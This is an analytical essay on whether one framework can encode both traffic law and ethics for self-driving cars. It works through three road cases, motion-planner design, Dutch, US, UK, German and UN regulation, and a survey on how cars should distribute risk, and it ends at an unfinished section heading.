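# Whether one ethical framework can represent both the ethics and the law of self-driving car decisions

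## What the question asks and how a self-driving car decides

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate with little or no help from a person. Some models need a driver who is ready to take over. Others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the best-known fleet of these belongs to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

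People expect a self-driving car to drive lawfully and in a way they can defend morally. On most trips, the same manoeuvre satisfies both expectations. Sometimes the lawful manoeuvre and the morally better one seem to differ, and programmers have to decide in advance what the car will do. A single framework would let them state the legal and ethical demands together and resolve conflicts between them. Whether such a framework is possible depends partly on what "single" means and partly on how a car's software handles rules.

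### Three road cases

Every framework is tested on the same three cases. All three take place on a two-lane road, with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line that drivers may not cross.

- Case A: a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. Braking may not be enough to avoid a collision. The oncoming lane is empty.
- Case B: a pedestrian steps out in the same way, but another car is approaching in the oncoming lane.
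- Case C: a parked van blocks the lane. Nobody is in danger and the oncoming lane is clear, but the local traffic code (the written rules of the road) makes no exception for obstructions.

Cases A and B follow two scenarios from *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), set on a road with a double yellow line. Braking alone can fail to prevent a collision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even with no delay in detecting the danger. If the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the car is still moving at about 18 km/h when it reaches them. Something like Case A may already have happened in San Francisco, where cyclists filmed a Waymo crossing a double solid yellow line. Waymo said the car was avoiding a potential collision, according to GovTech's *Wrong-Way Waymo Avoided San Francisco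 Crash, Company Says*. But the car then drove against oncoming traffic for nearly two blocks, much farther than the short detour that Case A requires.

Case C is less dramatic and surely more common. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently double-parked, and Herger thinks the double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. That seems inconsistent with what Waymo had told the press a year earlier. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, said that road rules can conflict, since a driver should not cross a double yellow line and should not obstruct traffic either. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymos now go round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. The behaviour may vary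 with the street or the software version, or Herger may have misjudged the cause of the queue; one video cannot settle it. Case C is also simpler than Ludwick's example, which sets one traffic rule against another. The ban on crossing is the only traffic rule involved in Case C, so the reasons for going round the van have to come from somewhere else.

### How a motion planner compares paths

The driving software works in layers. Perception software turns sensor data into a picture of lanes, signs, vehicles and people, and prediction software estimates where the vehicles and people will go next. A behaviour planner chooses a manoeuvre, such as keeping to the lane or moving left. The motion planner then compares possible paths over the next few seconds and picks one to drive. D'Amato and colleagues put this period at about ten seconds. The planner repeats the comparison continually as new data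 arrive, so the chosen path can change.

The comparison is usually an optimisation problem. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) gives the standard form, in which the planner minimises a cost function, which scores things like smoothness and comfort, subject to constraints that derive from the chosen manoeuvre, from safety and from what the car can physically do. The planner rules out any path that violates a constraint, but a cost only makes a path less attractive, and other considerations can outweigh it.

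Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a small example of a cost function:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's position and its desired path at the i-th moment of the plan, and δ(j) is the steering angle at step j. The first sum grows as the car strays from the path, and the second grows as it steers more abruptly. C₁ and C₂ are weights that the programmers choose. Raising C₂ makes the car steer more gently but follow the path less closely. Nothing in this formula is moral yet, but programmers can add terms to it or put limits on it. A norm such as the ban on crossing the centre line may enter in at least four ways.

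If the line is a constraint, the planner discards every path that crosses it, however good the path is otherwise. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that has hard constraints on both lane boundaries and meets an obstacle in its lane. The car brakes to a stop and stays there, and together with the obstacle it forms a bigger obstacle for the traffic behind. Programmers can also impose the constraint one layer higher. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that retrieves the traffic rules for the current scene and, in a no-passing zone, disables the lane changes needed for overtaking.

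Constraints fail when no path satisfies all of them. Suppose that in Case A the programmers have constrained the car not to cross the line and not to hit the pedestrian. Every path in the lane hits the pedestrian and every path around the pedestrian crosses the line, so the problem has no solution, but the car is still moving. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which holds as long as some path satisfies every constraint. When none does, the solver replaces the soft constraint with a very high penalty for violating it. As long as the penalty for hitting a person exceeds the penalty for crossing a line, the car in Case A will cross the line.

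Programmers can instead treat the line as a cost from the start. Suppose, in Case C, that crossing costs 8 units and each second at a standstill costs 1. Over a ten-second horizon, waiting costs 10, so the car goes round the van. If crossing costs 12 instead, the car waits, and it will make the same choice each time it replans unless the programmers let the cost of waiting build up from one plan to the next. Gerdes and Thornton favour costs for traffic rules and constraints for collisions, arguing that human drivers already weigh traffic rules against speed and convenience. Their simulated car passes on the left in a passing zone. Where passing is not normally allowed, they warn against lowering the cost of crossing the line if poor visibility could hide oncoming traffic.

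Rules can be ranked by priority instead of given numerical weights. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks the rule against crossing a solid line above the rule against crossing a dashed one. In a strict ranking, no gain on a lower rule makes up for breaking a higher one, so nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay a crossing is worth. Rulebooks, which are sets of rules with priorities among them, develop this idea.

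Finally, software can learn a norm from examples. Engineers can fit a cost function or, as Rezaee and Yadmellat propose, a set of constraints to recordings of human driving. The software then learns what drivers do, which may not match the rule. Manas and colleagues observe that models trained to predict other drivers reflect how often people obey the rules. A planner trained on San Francisco traffic would presumably learn to go round delivery vans, but it might also learn to roll through stop signs.

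### Value alignment and the ethical theories

Value alignment is the task of making a system follow the values and norms it ought to respect. Writers disagree about whether these include the law. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, define a value by what someone morally ought to do and explicitly distinguish this from what someone legally ought to do. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, include legal, social and moral concerns, and define a value conflict as a situation where every available option compromises some relevant value. The wider definition fits the road cases better, because under the narrow one, a car that waits behind the van in Case C is following a legal norm that lies outside alignment. Rakow and colleagues concede that they have no exact definition of alignment,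 since it is unclear how often an agent may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned.

Some recent work starts from the law instead. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats legal rules as one source of the norms that a system should follow. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues against presenting alignment with law and alignment with values as competitors, because a system that follows the spirit of a law rather than its letter has to work out the rule's purpose and act on it, which involves values. Case C illustrates this. The letter of the code requires the car to wait, but a solid centre line presumably exists to prevent head-on collisions, a risk that is absent when the oncoming lane is clear.

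*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) separates the normative question of which values a system should follow from the technical question of how to build them in. Ethical theories address the normative question, and four of them recur in writing about self-driving cars. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Deontologists hold that some acts are required and others forbidden, even when breaking these rules would lead to a better outcome. Contractualists judge acts by rules that people could reasonably accept as terms for living together. Virtue ethicists recommend doing what a person with good character traits, such as care and honesty, would do.

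Gerdes and Thornton match consequentialism to the planner's costs and deontology to its constraints. Virtue ethics can guide the choice of weights, so an automated taxi might give extra weight to its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, a Stanford thesis, uses the same pairing and tests the resulting designs in a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

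The pairing is a helpful analogy, but it can be taken too literally. A consequentialist could well want a hard constraint against crossing the line, because sensors make mistakes and a car that recalculates each time will sometimes get the answer wrong. A deontologist who thinks that duties vary in strength could also express them as weights. The mathematical form of a norm therefore does not show why anyone should accept it.

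### Three meanings of "single framework"

The phrase "single framework" can refer to three claims of quite different strength. It may mean one formalism, such as a notation or an optimisation problem, that represents legal and ethical norms together and yields a choice. It may mean one moral theory that grounds both, so that the reason to obey the centre line and the reason to spare the pedestrian both come from that theory. Or it may mean one authority, a person or body entitled to settle both what the law requires of the car and what ethics requires of it.

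A single formalism is the easiest to achieve, and Gerdes and Thornton more or less have one. Their planner combines traffic rules, collision avoidance and passenger comfort in one optimisation problem. In the same chapter, they conclude that "no single ethical framework appears sufficient", and they draw on several theories to specify the problem. They can consistently use one formalism without relying on one moral theory.

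The formalism settles little in Case B. Gerdes and Thornton sketch a hierarchy in which the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, and should not hit another vehicle unless avoiding it would conflict with that first rule. Read literally, this sends the car into the oncoming vehicle. D'Amato and colleagues, who include Gerdes, keep the car in its lane under maximum braking, because it may not breach its duty of care to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A planner with ranked constraints could carry out either instruction, so better notation won't resolve the disagreement, which is about what people on the road owe one another.

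A shared formalism, or even a shared theory, also doesn't establish who gets to choose the numbers. Van Lier and colleagues call this the challenge of authority selection, because somebody has to choose the values and it is impracticable for everyone to take part. If the legislature set a planner's penalty for crossing a line and the manufacturer set its margin around pedestrians, the planner would have one cost function but two authorities. Conversely, a legislature could enact a complete table of penalties as a political compromise, with no moral theory behind it. There would then be one authority over the car's conduct but no agreement about why the table is right, and critics could still deny that enacting it made it ethically correct.

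### Four tests for a candidate

A framework worth having should at least give a verdict in all three cases. A set of hard constraints with no rule for breaking ties fails this test in Case A. Passing the test shows little about whether the verdicts are good, especially in Case B, where informed people reach opposite conclusions.

The framework should also handle laws that have many exceptions and vary from place to place. Manas and colleagues describe a formal version of the solid-line rule with an exception that lets a careful driver cross to pass a stalled vehicle. D'Amato and colleagues discuss a code that lets drivers cross into the opposing lane to avoid a hazard or obstruction, and they accept that a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one. Under that code, Case C is no longer a conflict. A car that travels between the two jurisdictions needs a framework whose legal content can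 change at the border while its ethical content stays the same.

The third requirement is a record of which duty the car set aside and why. After a crash or a traffic stop, investigators will want to know more than that the chosen path had the lowest score. One monitoring system in the survey by Manas and colleagues might log that a car crossed its lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle, and that this deviation was acceptable in an emergency. The score doesn't include this information. An engineer can break the score down into its terms, but this shows the weights the programmers chose, not why they chose them.

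Lastly, people who use the framework should still be able to judge that a law is wrong. D'Amato and colleagues want cars to obey explicit traffic rules unless a collision is imminent, but they advise a developer who thinks a rule hinders mobility without improving safety to raise it with regulators. The developer can make that complaint only by appealing to some standard other than the rule itself. In Case C, then, a framework must let people say both that the code requires the car to wait behind the van and that the code ought to contain an exception.

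## What traffic law requires of a self-driving car

The only law considered so far in the three road cases is the ban on crossing a solid centre line. Traffic law also contains vaguer duties, rules about which rule prevails, and liability for harm, and several of these apply to the same manoeuvre. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) examines how they fit together in Dutch traffic legislation and what that legislation would require a self-driving car to do. Prakken, who works on computer models of legal reasoning, considers the main features of the Dutch legislation similar to those of other Western countries, especially in Europe.

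### Precise rules, open terms and a general ban

The Dutch Road Traffic Act contains only a few provisions on how to drive, and a lower regulation on traffic rules and signs contains most of the detail. These detailed rules are mostly concrete, because strangers who meet at a junction have to coordinate within seconds and can't reason from first principles. The rules also hardly ever mention a driver's state of mind, so programmers can work out when a car must give way without first settling whether software can intend anything.

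Some of these rules nevertheless contain open-textured terms, which take judgement to apply. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. They must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Other terms are clear to most people but hard for a machine to apply. Drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty and may not cut across a motorised funeral procession, so perception software has to recognise signs such as a limp or a hearse.

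American traffic codes use open terms even for basic duties. Each state writes its own code, but all draw on a national model, the Uniform Vehicle Code, in which D'Amato and colleagues identify three basic duties. A driver must stay within a single lane "as nearly as practicable", leaving it only after checking that the move is safe, and must keep both a following distance and a speed that are "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. A car's planning software needs numbers for each of these duties, and courts supply some guidance. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court found that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane to some degree when this is prudent to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. Courts apply other provisions literally. A Florida court accepted that police could stop a driver for halting more than 12 inches from the kerb. Such rulings apply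 only in their own state, and few traffic violations reach an appeal court, so developers will often find no such guidance.

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act ranks above the detailed traffic rules. It forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. Prakken treats it as a fallback against dangerous or obstructive behaviour that no detailed rule prohibits. He also treats it as an implicit exception to the detailed rules, so it prevails when doing what a rule requires or permits would create danger or impede traffic.

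An incident in California illustrates the fallback role. Police there stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety reasons. But California forbids driving so slowly as to impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless safety, a gradient or another law makes the low speed necessary. Prakken argues that in the Netherlands the car would have violated Article 5. Applying Article 5 would not have required an exception to the speed limit, because a limit forbids driving faster and doesn't entitle anyone to drive at whatever lower speed they like.

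The road cases depend on Article 5's role as an exception. In Case A, keeping to the lane endangers the pedestrian, so under Dutch law Article 5 would presumably override the rule against crossing the line. In Case B, staying in the lane endangers the pedestrian and crossing the line endangers the people in the oncoming car, so Article 5 counts against both. Case C is less clear. A car that waits behind the van holds up traffic, which suggests that Article 5 allows it to pass. Yet Prakken gives almost exactly this manoeuvre, passing a stationary vehicle where lane changes are forbidden and there is no oncoming traffic, as an example of conduct that is illegal but socially acceptable. Perhaps the van impedes traffic and the car waiting behind it does not, in which case the exception never applies, though a Dutch court might disagree.

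Dutch law also ranks its traffic rules. Traffic signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override signs about giving way. Where speed limits conflict, the lowest applies. Instructions from police officers and other authorised officials override both signs and rules, so a car that an officer stops on a junction must stay there despite the ban on blocking junctions. Waymo's recall over police hand signals concerned instructions of this kind.

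Two general principles settle many of the remaining conflicts. A higher law overrides a lower one, so Article 5, which is part of a statute, overrides the regulation. A specific rule also overrides a general one, so the duty to give way to trams overrides the duty to give way to traffic from the right. Even so, a programmer cannot rely on the legislation alone, because the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide in 2002 that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way to everyone else, whatever the ordinary priority rules require.

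### Liability and the duty of care

Liability rules determine who pays after a crash, but they also guide driving, since a rational driver wants to avoid paying damages. Under Article 185 of the Dutch Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for harm to pedestrians and cyclists even if nobody broke a traffic rule. The owner can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, roughly an event for which the driver was in no way to blame. Courts rarely accept this defense. A technical defect doesn't qualify, and unusual weather generally doesn't. A pedestrian's mistake qualifies only if it was so improbable that the driver could not reasonably be expected to allow for it, and Dutch courts don't consider suddenly crossing the road that improbable. For children under 14, the mistake must amount to recklessness bordering on intent. Article 185 doesn't apply when two motor vehicles collide, but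 even then only a perfect driver can fully escape liability.

Prakken infers that a car should avoid collisions at all reasonable cost and anticipate other people's mistakes. In Cases A and B, what the car does in the seconds before the pedestrian appears therefore matters. The car at 50 km/h could not stop within 12 metres. At 30 km/h, with the same braking and no delay, it would need about five metres. Dutch courts expect extra care near bus stops, pedestrian crossings and obstacles, so if the street had any of these, the owner would probably have to explain why the car was going 50 km/h.

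There is little Dutch case law on emergencies. In the closest case that Prakken mentions, a driver swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to an empty car, which has nobody inside to protect.

In the United States, the duty of care provides similar cues. A driver who fails to take reasonable care is negligent and may have to pay for the harm that results. The standard is how a reasonable person would have driven, and a driver can obey every written rule and still fail to meet it. California's standard instructions for civil juries, which D'Amato and colleagues cite, require drivers to keep a lookout and control their speed and movement, and they extend the duty beyond the vehicle code. The instructions also refer to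 a 1959 ruling that ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid the collision. The Uniform Vehicle Code makes part of this duty a traffic rule by requiring every driver to exercise due care to avoid hitting a pedestrian, whatever its other provisions require.

In Case A, a car in California that brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian obeys the written rule against crossing the centre line, but someone may still be held liable for negligence. If the car swerves across the line, it breaks that rule, and whether it acted lawfully may depend on the necessity defence, which can excuse breaking a rule to avoid a greater harm.

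### Who is answerable when nobody drives

Most of these norms apply to a driver. When software drives, the driver might be the person behind the wheel, the car itself or its manufacturer. Prakken sets aside the question of which it is, because programmers need to know only that the car should keep right, not whose duty this is. That seems fair for writing the software, but after a violation a court or regulator has to hold somebody responsible, and a car can't pay a fine. Article 185 avoids this problem by making the owner liable, whoever or whatever was driving.

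The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's responsibilities among several parties. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the Act's test for self-driving. The entity may be the manufacturer or the developer, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. For journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, the government can license an operator to detect and deal with problems. A person who sits behind the wheel as the "user-in-charge" is generally immune from prosecution for traffic offences, with exceptions such as using the vehicle in a dangerous state.

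Section 44 of the UK Act also uses a legal fiction to classify what the car does. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does anything that would be an offence, or would make someone liable to a penalty charge, had an individual been in control. Courts and regulators must also assume that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind. This presumably keeps offences that require intent from applying to software. It might also weaken a defence that depends on what the driver believed about the danger, which could matter in Case A.

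### Laws written for automated driving

According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), Germany was the first country to comprehensively regulate self-driving cars on public roads. Its Autonomous Driving Act, which added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, took effect in July 2021, four years after a government-appointed ethics commission issued its report.

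Section 1e requires a vehicle to be able to follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers, and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each and rank human life highest. A car that must hit either a fence or a cyclist should therefore hit the fence. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics, such as age.

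In Case B, this rules out comparing the pedestrian's age with the ages of the people in the oncoming car, but it doesn't settle which way the car should go or whether two lives count for more than one. Kirchmair thinks legislators should decide these questions because manufacturers have no right to make such life-or-death decisions. He faults the Act for not regulating them comprehensively.

Under the German law, a car that could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, which will often mean stopping. It then suggests manoeuvres to a technical supervisor, a person who oversees the car remotely, and sends the data needed to assess them. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if that would endanger anyone.

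This procedure fits Case C closely. The car waits behind the van and proposes going round it, and a human supervisor decides. Section 1e doesn't specify when the supervisor should approve a breach, so the supervisor, rather than the software, has to weigh the rule against the reasons for passing. The procedure is less suited to a sudden emergency like Case A, because it is meant for continuing a journey and there is no time to ask the supervisor. The accident-avoidance system would presumably govern the swerve instead.

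The British Act requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously both "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A vehicle can therefore meet the legal standard even if it might sometimes break a rule. The definition concerns what a vehicle is likely to do in the places and circumstances where it is meant to drive, so crossing the line once in Case A would not show that the risk had been too high. However, once a vehicle has committed an infraction, the government may suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the responsible company's consent.

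When assessing safety, the government must take into account a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten draft principles. The first is to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament is due to consider the final statement in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement takes effect.

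The United Nations rules of June 2026 are more general. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the framework on 24 June, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). It includes a Global Technical Regulation, accompanied by a UN Regulation on vehicle approval. According to UN News (2026), automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that it complies with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

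Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes two requirements from the draft technical regulation that are relevant to emergencies. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither requirement settles whether a car may cross a centre line to avoid a collision or reduce its severity. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that negotiators proposed revised guidance in May for the draft UN Regulation's paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic. That paragraph resembles the second half of the Dutch Article 5 and raises the same problem in Case C, where a car that obeys the centre line may hold up traffic.

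Neither UN instrument replaces national traffic rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, countries that have signed the agreement behind the technical regulation are expected to start incorporating some or all of it into their own law, but they can decline if they explain why in writing. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

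### From legal text to planner requirements

A planner can't apply a phrase like "reasonable and prudent" directly. Prakken compares three ways to make a car comply with the law. With regimentation, engineers build the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and they can check its behaviour against a model of the law before it goes on the road. With reasoning, the car uses a representation of the law to work out what the law requires as it drives. With training, the car learns lawful behaviour from many examples, and engineers test the result but can't guarantee that the car will obey the law.

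Regimentation works only in situations engineers can foresee, and open traffic is too varied for them to foresee everything. Reasoning works well for exceptions and priorities, which researchers already know how to represent in formal logic, but not for open-textured terms. A program could try to use past court decisions to interpret these terms, but Prakken finds Dutch case law too sparse and inconsistent to provide reliable driving instructions. Training avoids the need to define every term, but the legal rules the car learns stay implicit, so engineers may not notice that they are incomplete.

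For this reason, Prakken thinks engineers need a formal statement of the law whichever method they choose. They can't just check a manoeuvre against one article at a time, because its lawfulness depends on which rules prevail. Dutch drivers must keep to the right-hand lane, for example, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and an official's instruction overrides both rules. Prakken proposes writing down the rules and their priorities as they appear in the legislation, then using a program to turn the priorities into explicit exceptions. The right-hand lane rule becomes "keep right unless there is a motorway jam, an official directs otherwise, or another listed exception applies". An engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam can then link that behaviour to a specific provision and its exceptions.

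His suggestion for open-textured terms is more modest. A car doesn't need the full meaning of "as much as possible" if it follows a policy that reliably complies with the term, and industry and government could agree on such policies as standards. For example, a minimum gap in seconds, adjusted for weather, could stand in for a "reasonable and prudent" following distance. But a policy can be so cautious that it breaks another norm, as Google's 25 mph cap did.

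Writing out the rules by hand takes experts a lot of work, and they have to revise the rules when the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model for much of this work. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and built a classification of traffic scenes with 227 categories, such as "T-intersection". The model, the fairly small Qwen3-8B, identifies which categories each provision covers. For this step, the researchers trained a short machine-readable prompt for each category and left the model itself unchanged. When the car encounters a scene, the system retrieves every provision whose categories are all present. The model then sorts their content into things the car must do and things it must not do.

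Jian and colleagues tested the matching and the derivation separately. When matching provisions to categories, the system found 95% of the correct categories, and 76% of the categories it assigned were correct. To test the derivation, they reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of categories and compared the system's output with requirements people had derived by hand. The table gives F1 scores, which combine completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For the derived requirements, the score measures how many words the output shares with the requirements derived by hand.

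| Task | Best alternative method | Jian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to scene categories | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Deriving what the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 |
| Deriving what the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 |

The gains are 29.1, 36.9 and 38.2 percentage points. Jian and colleagues call the last two relative gains, but this understates them because both scores roughly doubled. Shared words are a crude measure of legal accuracy, since a requirement can lose a word such as "unless" and still score well. On a measure that gives credit for paraphrases, the system scored 0.590 for what the car must do and 0.695 for what it must not do. Errors in matching can also have legal consequences. If the model gives a provision one category too many, the system will overlook it in scenes where it applies, and if a category is missing, the system will apply the provision too widely.

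The researchers also used their method to monitor 20 self-driving systems in a national competition in China. Of these, 85% illegally crossed lane markings, including double solid yellow lines, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The test scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so these figures don't show how often the systems would break the law on ordinary roads. Experts confirmed the violations that the method reported, which suggests that it can detect clear breaches.

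Detecting a breach is different from deciding whether it was justified. A monitor that checks only for line crossings would flag both the car in Case A and a car that crossed for no reason. Jian and colleagues accept that future systems need more flexible constraints for dangerous situations in which temporarily departing from the rules may be justified. Their system sorts requirements into duties and prohibitions but has no separate category for a general exception like the one Prakken finds in Article 5.

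## Whether a vehicle needs both legal and ethical constraints

This section presents the case that a self-driving car needs both legal and ethical constraints. On this view, obeying traffic law is not enough, even though much of it exists to protect people, and neither is following sound moral principles without a traffic code.

1. Traffic law permits more than one way of carrying out most manoeuvres.
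2. Choosing among the lawful ways distributes risk among people.
3. Anyone who distributes risk among other people needs a moral justification for doing so.
4. People disagree about which distributions are justified.
5. People who never accepted a manufacturer's moral views have a claim to publicly made rules.
6. Therefore the design of a self-driving car needs both ethical reasons and public law.

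Premises 1 to 3 support the need for ethics, and premises 4 and 5 support the need for law. None of them involves an unavoidable crash, so the argument does not depend on how often such crashes happen. This is an advantage because Rakow and colleagues consider classical moral dilemmas rare in everyday traffic but trade-offs between values common.

### What the law leaves open in ordinary driving

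Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist on its right while traffic approaches on its left. The car has 3 metres of clearance to divide between the two sides, and the local code requires at least 1.5 metres beside a cyclist. It may lawfully leave the cyclist 1.5, 2 or 2.5 metres, but any extra room for the cyclist narrows the gap to the oncoming traffic. It may also stay behind the cyclist, which delays its passengers and the drivers behind them.

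Rakow and colleagues use the same manoeuvre to show that people can object to lawful driving, since a car that passes closely but legally may still intimidate cyclists. They suggest that developers simulate such encounters, vary the light and the road surface, and ask the people affected what bothers them. The answers might include spray and noise, which a minimum passing distance does not address.

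Speed past parked cars involves a similar choice. Both 30 and 50 km/h are within a 50 km/h limit, but with the braking assumed earlier, a car needs nearly three times as much road to stop from 50 as from 30. A child who runs out from between two vans therefore has a much better chance at 30. Driving 200 metres at 30 instead of 50 takes about ten seconds longer. The law also allows a range of following distances, since several gaps can be "reasonable and prudent". A longer gap protects the people in the car ahead, but on a busy road other drivers cut into it and fewer cars get through each green light.

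Even within the posted speed limit, the law narrows a driver's choice of speed without removing it. The duty of care and the general ban on causing danger in the Dutch Article 5 apply at every moment, so a driver who passes a school at 50 km/h as the children come out is probably negligent even if the sign allows that speed. But a court that applies a standard of reasonable care asks only whether the driver fell below it, not which of the acceptable options was best. On an ordinary street, it would presumably accept either 30 or 40 km/h.

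The first premise would fail if a regulator fixed all these quantities for every type of street. But the regulator would then need grounds for choosing the numbers, so it would still have to decide how to divide the risk.

### How lawful choices distribute risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that every manoeuvre in regular traffic redistributes risk, because it changes both the probability of a collision and its likely severity. They also surveyed a representative sample in Germany, in a preregistered study, about how a car should distribute this risk. Participants saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that one more likely. The overall probability of a collision was very small, but it was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially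 towards either side. Any collision would kill everybody involved.

Each participant judged one of 29 situations. These differed in how many people sat in the other two cars, whether a cyclist replaced the car on the right, and whether the participant was told to imagine riding in the self-driving car.

The middle is the best choice for avoiding crashes, but it may not lead to the fewest expected deaths. In a made-up example, suppose the car on the left carries five people, the car on the right carries one, and the self-driving car is empty.

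| Position of the self-driving car | Hits left car, per million passes | Hits right car, per million passes | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearer the right | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Moving right causes more crashes but fewer deaths. It also nearly doubles the risk to the only person in the right-hand car, who has done nothing to deserve it.

On average, participants moved the car away from the fuller vehicle, and they moved it further as the imbalance grew. With one person on each side, they left it almost in the middle. The shifts were modest. In the regression for the empty car, a vehicle carrying five people got about nine steps more room than one carrying the same number of people as its neighbour. Cyclists got slightly more room than a lone motorist, but this difference was statistically clear only when the car opposite carried four or five people.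 Cyclists' greater vulnerability cannot easily explain the difference, because a crash in the survey was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the extra room might be fair because cyclists impose less risk on others.

Participants who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car positioned it in much the same way, even though leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies of unavoidable crashes had found that people prefer to ride in cars that protect them above all else. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, 51 participants who were asked to find the safest position for themselves chose step 49.5 on average, which is the middle.

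Survey respondents faced no actual risk, so they may have been more generous than they would be on the road. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both control questions correctly and were included in the results, so the final group may be less representative than the original one. The survey also does not test whether ordinary manoeuvres distribute risk, because its designers built that assumption into the task. Support for premise 2 comes from the geometry of the road, where giving one person more room often leaves another with less. The survey shows that many people do not think minimising crashes settles who should get that room.

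Even if self-driving cars reduce crashes overall, they may not reduce the risk to each person. In *Enter Technico*, a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) warns that risk could shift from people inside cars to vulnerable people outside them. Some of this inequality is unintended. Children, for example, are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller than adults, and better engineering can reduce this disadvantage but perhaps not eliminate it. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment of this kind is acceptable.

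A manufacturer should probably have to give reasons for how its vehicles distribute risk, even though human drivers are not asked to. Drivers distribute risk case by case, mostly without noticing. A manufacturer that sets a passing distance does so in advance for every cyclist its fleet will pass, and it has time to consider the alternatives.

### Whether liability could take the place of ethics

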